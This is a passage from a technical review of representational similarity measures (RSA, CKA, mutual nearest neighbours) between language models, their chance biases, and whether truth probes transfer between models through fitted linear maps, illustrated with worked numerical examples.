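| 2 and 4 | 25 (5) | 18 (5) | −5 | −3 |
| 3 and 4 | 13 (3) | 14 (4) | 1 | −1 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two columns of distances, usually by rank. For m pairs without ties, the rank correlation is

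RSA = 1 − 6 Σ δ² / (m(m² − 1)),

where δ is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two models. Four of the six pairs differ by one rank here and the other two agree, so RSA is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the dot products. If K_ij is the dot product of model C's centred activations for statements i and j, and L_ij is the same for model D, then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²).

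The sums cover the whole table, so they include each pair twice and the dot product of each statement with itself. Those self-products are 9, 2, 2 and 13 in C, and 5, 3, 3 and 9 in D. The numerator is 2 × 65 from the pairs plus 174 from the self-products, or 304. The sums of squares are 508 for C and 200 for D, so CKA is 304/√101,600, or 0.95.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the identity of each input's k closest neighbours. It is the average share of these neighbours that the two models have in common:

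mutual k-NN = (1/n) Σ |N_C(i) ∩ N_D(i)| / k,

where n is the number of inputs and N_C(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in model C. With k = 1, the models agree on the nearest neighbour of statements 1, 3 and 4. They disagree on statement 2, whose nearest neighbour is statement 3 in C and statement 1 in D. The score is 0.75.

RSA and CKA are closely related. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that linear CKA equals the cosine similarity between two tables of squared distances after their rows and columns are centred. Without centring, the cosine can be misleadingly high because distances are never negative. For C and D, it is 0.97 instead of 0.95. For three points in a plane, the uncentred cosine can't fall below 1/3, even when CKA is zero. Rank correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts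 the average rank.

### Which changes of coordinates affect the scores

Linear CKA stays the same when all of a model's activations are rotated, shifted by a constant or multiplied by one positive number. These changes also preserve the order of Euclidean distances, so rank-based RSA and nearest neighbours stay the same too. This is useful for comparing transformers, because their residual streams can differ by a rotation without any difference in behaviour. RSA loses this property under some other distance measures. Many researchers use one minus the correlation between two activations' entries, which a rotation can change.

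Multiplying just the second entry of every activation in model C by ten lowers CKA from 0.95 to 0.68 and RSA from 0.89 to 0.77. A linear probe on C would still give exactly the same outputs if its second weight were divided by ten. A linear map can therefore carry probes well between two models even when their CKA is low. The unusually large coordinates found in many transformers can dominate the score in the same way, so some researchers clip extreme values before comparing models.

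A score that was unaffected by every invertible linear map would rate all pairs of models as equally similar when there are fewer inputs than dimensions. For example, the activations for 1,000 texts in a space of 4,096 dimensions will usually be linearly independent, so some invertible linear map sends them exactly onto almost any other 1,000 activations in a space of that size.

Of the three measures, mutual nearest neighbours is the least sensitive to distortion. The score stays the same as long as each input keeps the same set of neighbours, even if distant groups of inputs move closer together or farther apart.

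### Why unrelated activations can score highly

Ordinary CKA can be high for unrelated activations if there are too few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for tables of random numbers. With n inputs and activations of lengths p and q, the expected score is about

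√( p/(p + n + 1) · q/(q + n + 1) ).

Random vectors as long as the activations of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B (2,048 and 4,096 entries) give a CKA of 0.96 with 100 inputs, 0.73 with 1,000 and 0.22 with 10,000. A CKA of 0.7 between these models on 1,000 texts would therefore be no higher than random vectors would produce.

The inflation comes from the diagonal of each table, which holds the dot product of each input's activation with itself. These entries are squared lengths, so they are positive in both models and add to the numerator whether or not the models agree. They matter more when activations have more dimensions, because a squared length adds up thousands of positive terms, while the terms in the dot product of two unrelated activations have mixed signs and largely cancel. In the example, the diagonal contributes 174 of the numerator's 304.

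Pairing the two models' activations at random shows how much of a score the diagonal can explain. Averaged over all possible pairings, the numerator of CKA is

(Σ K_ii)(Σ L_ii) / (n − 1).

For C and D this is 26 × 20 / 3, or 173.3, so the average CKA under random pairing is 0.54. The average depends only on the diagonals and the overall size of the tables. Variation in real activations often lies mostly along a few directions, which lowers the average, so the formula for random numbers may overstate the problem for language models.

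The inflation also occurs when models really are similar. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) consider two sets of activations that share a fixed fraction ρ of their variance. With unlimited data their CKA is ρ², so sharing half the variance gives 0.25. But if the number of inputs stays fixed while the activations gain dimensions, the measured CKA approaches 1 for any ρ above zero. Two wide models can therefore appear more alike than two narrow ones, even when each pair shares the same fraction of its variance.

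### Correcting for chance

The debiased version of CKA sets the diagonals to zero and then corrects the remaining entries for their averages. Let k_i and l_i be the sums of row i in the two tables without the diagonal. The corrected numerator is

U(K, L) = Σ_{i≠j} K_ij L_ij + (Σ k_i)(Σ l_i) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ k_i l_i / (n − 2),

and the debiased score is U(K, L)/√(U(K, K) · U(L, L)). For unrelated activations the expected numerator is zero. The score can be slightly negative, which simply means that the models agree less than expected by chance.

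For C and D, U(K, L) is 130 + 86.7 − 174 = 42.7, and the debiased score is 0.97, which is higher than the uncorrected score. With four inputs, only two numbers in each corrected table can vary freely, so large positive or negative scores often occur by chance. Debiasing removes the systematic inflation but doesn't correct for having too few inputs.

Murphy and colleagues tested the correction on random numbers and on brain recordings. They compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. They then compared brain responses to photographs with the activations of two image-recognition networks. Shuffling the photographs, which paired each brain response with a network's activation for a different image, barely lowered ordinary CKA, but debiased CKA was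 near zero after shuffling. With the correct pairing, debiased CKA was positive for some visual areas in the brain scans but showed no agreement for a second type of brain recording.

Gröger and colleagues turn the shuffling itself into a correction that works for any score. They compute the score with the correct pairing, then shuffle one model's inputs a few hundred times and compute it again after each shuffle. The threshold τ is the value that roughly 95 percent of all these scores do not exceed. For a score whose maximum is 1, the calibrated version is

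(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score is below τ. Perfect agreement still gives 1.

The four statements allow only 24 pairings, so we can check them all. The correct pairing gives the highest CKA, 0.954, and the next highest is 0.860. With 0.860 as the threshold, the calibrated score is (0.954 − 0.860)/(1 − 0.860), or 0.67. The agreement is barely significant, since a random pairing would rank first one time in 24, and the calibrated score suggests weaker agreement than the raw CKA does.

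In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. RSA by rank correlation stayed near zero for unrelated activations of any length. For mutual nearest neighbours, the expected score under random pairing is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, whatever the length of the activations. This is 1/3 in the four-statement example and about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

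A shuffle only tests whether the agreement exceeds chance. Two untrained networks could pass because both reflect the wording of the inputs. The test also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which is doubtful for datasets built from a few topics or sentence templates. Shuffling such a dataset freely makes agreement about topics look like agreement about finer distinctions. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data. For truth datasets, this could mean shuffling statements only within a topic.

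### Picking the best pair of layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and two with 80 layers each have 6,400. The highest score tends to rise with the number of pairs by chance alone, so deeper models tend to get higher reported scores even when their representations are unrelated.

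Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess of the best score over the average grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so going from 1,024 to 6,400 pairs raises that limit by only about an eighth. But deeper models tend to have longer activations, so the two sources of inflation usually occur together.

Gröger and colleagues correct for selecting the highest-scoring pair of layers by applying one shuffle to all the layers of a model, recomputing the score for every pair and recording the new maximum. Repeating this shows how high the best score tends to be by chance. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not correct for the selection, because the selection happens after the calibration. In simulations with unrelated activations, the uncorrected maximum was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two,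 while the corrected maximum stayed stable.

### What the scores show about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The debate about these corrections centres on evidence from Huh and colleagues, who claimed in 2024 that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs and found that models that did well on more tasks were more alike. They also gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. Better language models matched vision models more closely in which image–caption pairs they placed near each other.

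Huh and colleagues mainly scored alignment by mutual nearest neighbours, the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, for the best pair of layers. They had tried CKA first but found only a very weak trend. They argued that CKA was too strict for their purpose because it gives weight to the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Even with nearest neighbours, the highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two of the ten neighbours on average. That is about 16 times the chance level for a single pair of layers, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether the score meant strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

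Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of language and vision models with calibrated scores. The table shows how strongly several scores correlated with the language models' performance, before and after calibration. The Procrustes score measures the distance between two sets of activations after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible.

| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
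|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are close to which, but not on global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The table shows a clear contrast between the local and global trends in similarity, but all 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance on both scores. Because these pairs come from only 12 language models and 17 vision models, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a modest global trend or with none. Debiased CKA gives stronger evidence against a global trend. The re-analysis also weakens the original claim less than its title might suggest, because Huh and colleagues had relied mainly on nearest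 neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest neighbours are local and concern only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper adds the missing combination, a global score that depends only on which inputs are related. It uses each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that appear in both models' trees.

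On the same 204 pairs, this score survived calibration and generally rose with model size, much like the nearest-neighbour score. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the pairs. You and colleagues then required the models to agree on distances as well. They rescaled the distances in each model and gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of

exp(−|log(d_X / d_Y)| / τ),

where d_X and d_Y are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ now sets how much disagreement to tolerate. With τ = 0.1, the local and global scores fell to 39 and 35 percent of their original values. With τ = 0.01, both fell to about 6 percent. The scores must fall as τ shrinks, so You and colleagues put more weight on a second result, which is that the rise with model size also flattened.

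These settings are strict. With τ = 0.1, a link whose two lengths differ by 10 percent gets a weight of 0.39, so the local result is about what we would expect if the distance to every shared neighbour differed by that much. The result shows that exact distances differ between the models, but they could still be roughly similar. However, distances between inputs in high-dimensional spaces often vary little, so a 10 percent difference may be as large as the gap between near and distant neighbours.

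The evidence from spanning trees is less global than it appears. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. For models C and D, both trees consist of the links 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, each of which joins a statement to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models studied, about 88 percent of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links, so the tree score mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. The number of other shared links was higher than chance but showed no established trend with model size. You et al. are therefore right that some global relations survive calibration, but there is little evidence that these relations converge as models grow.

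*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the link between language performance and nearest-neighbour agreement weakens when the set of inputs grows. This may be partly because the test gets harder. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, models need only group items into the same broad kinds, but in a much larger set the ten nearest items may differ only in fine details. *From Plato to Aristotle* likewise attributes at least part of the drop in scores to this change of scale. If so, whether models converge depends on how fine a distinction the researcher has in mind.

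All these tests compare language models with models of images or video, and the language models in the main test date from 2022 and 2023. Two language models that process the same text have much more in common, so the contrast between local and global scores may not hold for them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* found that debiased CKA and chance-corrected nearest neighbours ordered alignment between language-model families the same way across depth and size. But it compared directions that promote particular words rather than activations.

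None of these scores can show what the models' shared arrangement represents. Landau and Keren (2026) make this point in *The Concept of Representation in ML* against the broader claim that convergence reveals the structure of reality. Two models might agree on which inputs are similar because both track a feature of the world, or because both track something else that occurs alongside it.

### Why published scores range from 0.2 to 0.9

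Reported similarity between language models from different families ranges from a CKA of about 0.2 for some small models to an RSA of almost 0.9. The studies used different similarity measures, texts, token positions and layers, which could explain most of this range.

The choice of score alone can make a large difference. The same activations from models C and D scored 0.75 on nearest neighbours, 0.89 on RSA, 0.95 on CKA and 1 on spanning trees. At the high end of published results, *Beyond Language* (2026) compares GPT-2 XL with models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, and those models with one another. It reports an RSA of 0.77 to 0.89 between models of different families and 0.93 between two Qwen models. However, it compares group averages within a subspace meant to capture reasoning regardless of format. Averaging removes differences between individual inputs, and restricting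 the comparison to a subspace removes others, so the scores may well be higher than they would be for single inputs in the full activation space.

The choice of texts can matter just as much. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared versions of a single model that had been fine-tuned to translate different languages. At layer 36, CKA between the versions was often above 0.95 on source-side text but sometimes below 0.20 on target-side text. These values span nearly the whole published range, even though the model family stayed the same. A researcher who tested only source-side text would have concluded that fine-tuning barely changed the representations.

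The measured similarity between models depends on which layers are compared. In an example from *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B shared no nearest neighbours for the same text. Yet layer 30 shared most of its neighbours with layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B, which is at a similar relative depth. Comparing layers with the same number would therefore understate the similarity between models of different depth, while searching for the best pair would overstate it unless the researcher corrected for the search.

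*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) avoids the search by comparing final layers. It examines five models with about a billion parameters each, trained separately on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish or Italian, and uses shuffled inputs as a control. This design makes the comparison easy to interpret, but final layers are closest to each model's own vocabulary and may not reflect what happens in the middle layers.

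Researchers must also decide how to reduce a text of many tokens to one activation. Huh and colleagues averaged over all tokens in the caption because the last token alone showed no strong alignment. Adding an instruction to complete a description of the image made the last token usable, though its scores were slightly lower than those from averaging. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses the last input token to compare models from eight families. Such results are hard to compare with results from averaged activations, even when both studies use linear CKA. The choice is especially important for truth because probes often use an activation near the end of a statement. A similarity score based on averages over the whole text can be high even if the activations at that position are quite different.

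## Why overall similarity says little about truth

A high similarity score, even one corrected for chance, does not show that two models represent truth in the same way. The score reflects every difference between inputs that affects the activations, and it gives far more weight to the differences with the largest effects. Topic and wording often change activations more than truth does, so two models can get an almost perfect score even if their representations of truth have nothing in common.

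### A near-perfect score without shared truth

Three more imaginary models show how this happens.

| Statement | Label | Model E | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | (4.47, 1) | (4.47, 1) | (4.47, 1) |
| The city of Paris is in Italy. | false | (4.47, −1) | (4.47, −1) | (−4.47, −1) |
| The Spanish word "uno" means "one". | true | (−4.47, 1) | (−4.47, −1) | (−4.47, 1) |
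| The Spanish word "uno" means "two". | false | (−4.47, −1) | (−4.47, 1) | (4.47, −1) |

In models E and F, the large first entry gives the topic. In E, the second entry gives the truth value, so a probe that reads only that entry classifies all four statements correctly. In F, the true and false statements have the same average activation, so no linear probe can separate them. Yet the CKA between E and F is 0.9975.

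To see why, split each model's table of dot products into the part K that comes from the first entry and the part T that comes from the second. Write ⟨P, Q⟩ for the sum of the products of matching cells in two tables, and call √⟨P, P⟩ the norm of P. E and F share the same K, with norm k. Their second parts, T_E and T_F, both have norm t, and ⟨K, T_E⟩, ⟨K, T_F⟩ and ⟨T_E, T_F⟩ are all zero. So

CKA = ⟨K + T_E, K + T_F⟩ / (‖K + T_E‖ ‖K + T_F‖) = k² / (k² + t²).

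Every cell of K is 20 or −20, and every cell of T_E and T_F is 1 or −1, so k = 80 and t = 4. Since t = 0.05k, CKA is 1/1.0025, or about 0.9975.

Models E and G are the reverse case. They share T_E, but their first entries are unrelated, so CKA is t²/(k² + t²), or 0.0025. The probe that reads the second entry still works perfectly on both models without change. Bias corrections would not fix the score in either case, because they only remove similarity due to chance, and the similarity between E and F in topic is real.

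Truth has a twentieth of the variance of topic in model E, but it gets only one four-hundredth of the weight, because CKA depends on the square of the variance. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derive this for any principal component, which is one of the perpendicular directions that statisticians rank by how much the data vary along them. If the components have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, replacing component j with noise lowers CKA from 1 to about

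1 − λ_j² / Σ λ_i².

The Procrustes score depends on the unsquared variance. E and F score 0.80 on the angular version that Cloos and colleagues use. Cloos and colleagues also adjusted random numbers until their CKA with recordings from monkeys' brains was close to 1. For one set of recordings, a classifier still recovered less about the monkeys' task from the adjusted numbers than from the recordings.

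Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness in BERT, an early language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, until CKA changed more than it would if the model were retrained from a different random seed. They had to delete 97 percent of the components to reach that threshold. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified sentiment as positive or negative had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The Procrustes distance reached its equivalent threshold after about 85 percent of the components were deleted, when accuracy was still 70 percent. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changes in CKA from layer to layer in the Llama-2 chat models mostly follow the top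 three or four components.

How much CKA reveals about truth depends on truth's share of the variance, which varies with the statements. Suppose two models agree about everything except truth, and the remaining variance is spread evenly over 20 directions. Their CKA would be about 0.62 if truth accounted for 15 percent of the variance, and 0.998 if it accounted for 1 percent. On Marks and Tegmark's single-topic datasets, true and false statements separate within the top two principal components, so CKA can reveal something about truth there. On a broad sample of web text, it probably reveals almost nothing about truth.

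Low similarity scores are no more informative than high ones. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations. *Contravariance Theory* proves that CKA can be close to zero for two networks that compute the same function and whose activations match exactly after an affine map.

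### Restricting the comparison to truth

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA measures how well simple probes on two models agree. Each input gets a random label of +1 or −1, and each model's probe scores the same inputs using the difference between the mean representations of the two groups. CKA is the average agreement between the two models' scores over all such labellings, normalised so that the maximum is 1. Truth is only one of very many labellings in this average, so one way to make the score specific to truth is to measure agreement for that labelling alone.

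Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a specific question could fix the labels instead. Let z be the list of truth labels, with equal numbers of true and false statements, and let K and L now be the two models' complete tables of centred dot products. Then Kz and Lz are, up to scale, the scores from the two models' mean-difference probes, and their agreement is

zᵀKLz / (‖Kz‖ ‖Lz‖).

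This is 1 for E and G, but undefined for E and F because F's mean difference is zero.

This measure also has a weakness, because whenever truth is decodable in both models, both sets of scores correlate with the labels and therefore with each other. If each set correlates with the labels at 0.8, the two sets will correlate at 0.64 even if they have nothing else in common. To find out whether the models agree on more than the labels, a researcher has to compare their scores separately for true statements and for false statements.

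Researchers can also use matched statements to remove topic and wording. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs in a single word, as in the table, and subtract the false statement's activation from the true one's. This largely cancels whatever the two sentences share. They can then compare the resulting differences across models instead of the activations themselves.

Running ordinary CKA on these differences would be a mistake. The difference for pair i is μ + e_i, where μ is the mean difference over all pairs, which is the truth direction the researcher wants to compare. CKA begins by centring, which subtracts μ and leaves only the deviations e_i. A model with a strong truth direction and a model with none could therefore get a perfect score.

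Leaving out the centring causes the opposite problem. Every cell of the table then includes |μ|², which is positive in any model with a nonzero mean difference. Suppose that in both models μ is perpendicular to every deviation and three times as long, and that the deviations in one model are unrelated to those in the other. The centred score is 0, but the uncentred score is at least 81/82, or about 0.99. The centred score shows whether the models agree on how the truth signal varies from pair to pair, while the uncentred score mostly shows that both have a consistent signal. Neither shows whether one model's μ corresponds to the other's, because that comparison requires shared coordinates.

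*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compares how truth directions for different kinds of fact are arranged in 14 small models from six families. For each category of fact, the study finds the main direction of the pair differences without centring them, so the mean difference stays in. It then computes the cosine between every two categories' directions and compares the pattern of 528 cosines across models. The patterns agreed to some extent in all 91 pairs of models. The average agreement was 0.798, a figure raised by correcting for how reliably each model's own pattern could be measured.

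This is better evidence of something shared than a map fitted to a single truth direction. A rotation can send any one direction to any other, but it can match dozens at once only if the angles between them are the same in both models. The angles may match because of wording, since categories whose facts are worded alike may have similar directions in any model. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop and read the activation there, so that the last token was the same in both sentences of a pair. The pattern was absent at the embedding layer, before the models had processed anything, which shows that the models compute it, but it could still reflect wording rather than truth.

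### Similarity and correct answers

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) examines whether overall similarity is related to correct answers. It tested 16 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems. A quarter of the problems came from TruthfulQA and the rest from tests of school mathematics, science and common sense. The main results are averages of uncorrected linear CKA over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models.

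| What they compared | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |
| Middle layers | 0.944 |
| Deep layers | 0.917 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |

The last two rows matter most for truth. Untrained models, whose weights are random, have learned nothing about which statements are true, and Bao and colleagues found that probes on one such model performed near chance. Yet untrained models had a higher CKA than trained ones. Chance inflation is unlikely to explain this, because untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours (0.592 against 0.435), and that score doesn't rise with the length of the activations. Models can evidently be very similar overall without representing truth at all.

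Usama and Chang conclude that training drives models apart from a similar starting point, but this does not follow from the similarity scores alone. Untrained models may be similar because their activations reflect the wording of the problem, while trained models may have other features in common, including some that no untrained model represents.

They also infer from the first two rows that models are most alike where their reasoning fails. On TruthfulQA, similarity was 0.084 higher on hard problems than on easy ones, and the gap was almost as large with the two biggest models included. In mathematics, however, models were more alike on easy problems. Pairs of models were also more similar on problems they answered differently (0.951) than on those they answered the same way (0.906). They propose that hard problems make attention more diffuse, which evens out the differences between models.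 In six models, attention was somewhat more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved.

A simpler possibility is that the hard and easy sets contain different kinds of text. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) tested how much the choice of inputs matters by comparing speech models with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. When they changed which vowels they compared, but not how many, the gap between two representations moved by 0.146 on average, while the gap they were trying to measure was only 0.055. Given shifts that large, a difference of 0.067 between the hard and easy problems is weak evidence about reasoning. A better test would match the two sets for subject, length and format.

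The absolute values are hard to interpret too. By the approximation for random numbers, unrelated vectors with 2,048 entries would score about 0.91 on the hard set's 201 problems and 0.90 on the easy set's 224. Real activations are less spread out, so the true inflation is probably smaller. It cannot explain much of the gap between the two sets, but it could explain much of the difference between these scores and other results. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a solo project on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, used debiased CKA and 10,000 texts. The highest score for any pair of layers was about 0.2 between families and 0.9 within the Llama family.

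Usama and Chang define the "decision" as the layer at which a probe for correctness first beats chance. Before that layer, models were very similar (0.875) although correctness was not yet decodable, which again suggests that overall similarity has little to do with whether correctness can be decoded. The reported drop to 0.274 after the decision is harder to accept. The 0.612 for trained models could be an average over all layers if about 44 percent of them come after the decision, but those layers could hardly average 0.274 when deep layers average 0.917. The paper does not reconcile these figures. It also gives the hard–easy gap for four base models as 0.117, although the two scores, 0.962 and 0.827, differ by 0.135.

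### What the correctness probes can show

The study's third claim is that models share information about correctness but don't use it. Usama and Chang trained a linear probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used it to predict whether a second model would. The transferred probes averaged 66 percent accuracy. Always guessing the second model's more common outcome, whether that is a correct or an incorrect answer, gives 62.9 percent, so the gain is about three percentage points.

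It is unclear how probes trained on one model were applied to another. Activations have 1,536 entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, so a probe trained on one cannot be applied to the other without some conversion. Neither the description of the probes nor the appendix on implementation mentions a map, padding or projection. Even when two models have activations of the same size, there is no reason to expect the entries to correspond. Until the conversion is known, the 66 percent figure is not evidence for or against a shared direction.

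Even a valid transfer result would not show that the models share a representation of correctness. The models are presumably more accurate on some of the four tests than on others, so a probe could predict many failures just by recognising mathematics problems. Scoring the probes within each test would remove this shortcut.

Correctness is also a different label from truth, so two models could represent the truth of every statement identically and still solve different problems. *Correctness Is a Direction* reports that the usual method for extracting a direction for correct answers mostly captures whether a text is an answer at all.

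Similarity scores also cannot show whether two models use information in the same way. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and encouraged units in some of them to specialise in one digit. The specialised networks had a CKA similarity of 0.976 with the ordinary ones, the same as the ordinary ones had with each other. But the specialised networks relied on more separate pathways for each digit and did slightly worse on heavily blurred images.

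To test directly whether models use the directions that best predict correctness, Usama and Chang removed those directions from each model's activations and counted how many answers changed. In the first test, which used the only five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5 percent of answers changed, or about one answer out of at most 70. A second test used eight models, each with 60 to 100 problems that at least ten models had solved. Between 3 and 7 percent of answers changed, with an average of 5.5 percent.

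The second test is large enough to suggest that these particular directions have little effect on answers. It has no control that removes random directions, so even the 5.5 percent may not be specific to correctness. The test also does not show that the models ignore the information, because a model can have several perpendicular truth directions, as Ying and colleagues found, and removing one leaves the others in place. A signal of whether an answer is right may also only reflect the model's confidence, in which case we would not expect removing it to change the answer. Even then, the model could still rely heavily on its representation of whether a statement is true.

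## Carrying a truth probe between models with a fitted linear map

A more direct test of a shared truth direction is to train a probe on one model and use it on another. Researchers usually convert between the models' coordinates with a linear map plus a constant shift, fitted to the activations that both models produce for the same texts.

### Fitting the map

The procedure has four steps.

1. Run several thousand neutral texts through models A and B, and record one activation per text from a chosen layer of each.
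2. Fit a map that predicts one model's activations from the other's.
3. Train a truth probe on A with labelled statements, and use the map to convert its weights for B.
4. Score the carried probe on B's activations for new labelled statements, and compare it with a probe trained on B.

Sadeghi and Becker took 8,000 sentences from Wikipedia and used each one twice, once in full and once cut off halfway. They read the activation at the last token. Because they cut only between words, this token belonged to the same word in every model, even though the models split text into tokens differently. They fitted the maps on 12,800 of the 16,000 texts and used the rest to choose settings.

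Their main method was ridge regression. If h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same text, ridge regression finds the matrix M and the shift b that minimise

Σ |h_B − M h_A − b|² + α |M|².

The sum runs over the texts, and |M|² is the sum of the squared entries of M. A map between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions has almost 17 million entries, so it can easily fit accidental patterns in a few thousand texts. The penalty α reduces this overfitting by keeping the entries small. Sadeghi and Becker chose the α that best predicted the held-out texts.

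Orthogonal Procrustes restricts the map to a rotation or reflection. After subtracting each model's average activation, the researcher computes the matrix C = Σ h_B h_Aᵀ and its singular value decomposition C = U S Vᵀ. The best such map is Q = U Vᵀ. It is less able to fit noise than an unrestricted linear map, but it cannot stretch or shrink any direction to correct for a feature that makes up more of the activation in one model than in the other.

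The ridge map and the rotation are closely related. As the ridge penalty α grows, the ridge matrix approaches C/α, and the rotation Q is C with all its singular values set to 1. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compared the two for carrying directions that promote particular words. Where cross-validation favoured a large penalty, the rotation kept 85 percent of the ridge map's steering effect.

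Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a theoretical reason to expect linear maps to work. A language model multiplies its final activation by a readout matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose two models with equally long activations give every text the same scores, so that U_B h_B = U_A h_A, where U_A and U_B are their readout matrices. If U_B has full rank, then

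h_B = (U_Bᵀ U_B)⁻¹ U_Bᵀ U_A h_A,

which is a linear map from A's activations to B's. Readouts with a constant term add a constant shift. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly agree. However, the argument applies to the final layer, and truth probes usually work best in the middle layers, where Lee and Kondor expect that the relation may not be affine. Whether a linear map is good enough there can only be settled by experiment.

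### Why probes and steering directions need different maps

A steering direction is a displacement, the difference between two activations. If we add δ to A's activation, the map's prediction for B changes by

(M(h_A + δ) + b) − (M h_A + b) = Mδ.

The forward map from A to B therefore carries a steering direction, and the constant shift cancels.

A probe turns an activation into a score. To use A's probe w on model B, we need an estimate of what A's activation would have been, which requires the reverse map, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting this into the probe gives

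wᵀh_A ≈ wᵀ(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)ᵀh_B + wᵀc.

The carried probe is therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the original probe. The last term adds the same amount to every score, so it does not affect the AUROC.

The two rules agree for a rotation, because if the forward map is Q, the reverse map is Qᵀ, and its transpose is Q again. The rules give different answers when a map stretches some directions more than others. We can see this with the imaginary model A from the first table and a new model H, whose second entry is always ten times as large as A's.

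| Statement | Label | Model A | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | true | (3, 1) | (3, 10) |
| The Spanish word "imaginar" means "to imagine". | true | (5, 3) | (5, 30) |
| The city of Baghdad is in China. | false | (1, 1) | (1, 10) |
| The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | false | (1, 3) | (1, 30) |

In model A, the probe (2, −1) gives the scores 5, 7, 1 and −1, so its AUROC is 1. The reverse map divides the probe's second entry by ten, and the resulting probe, (2, −0.1), gives the same four scores in model H. The forward map would instead produce (2, −10), with scores of −94, −290, −98 and −298. The second entry then outweighs the first, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. For steering, the forward map is the right one because it converts displacements in A into the matching displacements in H. Moving from the third statement to the second, for example,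 is a displacement of (4, 2) in A and (4, 20) in H.

Both rules appear in an earlier paper, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), by Chen, Merullo and colleagues, who trained the forward and reverse maps together so that each would undo the other. They took directions that switch the language of a model's response and transferred them between two sizes of Gemma. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Sadeghi and Becker instead fitted the two maps separately and compared how well probes and steering directions transfer between the same models.

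### Truthfulness in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all trained to follow instructions, and took activations from a layer a little under halfway through each model. For truthfulness, they used the 817 TruthfulQA questions and their 5,882 reference answers, each labelled true or false. They gave the models each answer together with its question. They trained the probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. For sentiment, they used 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews.

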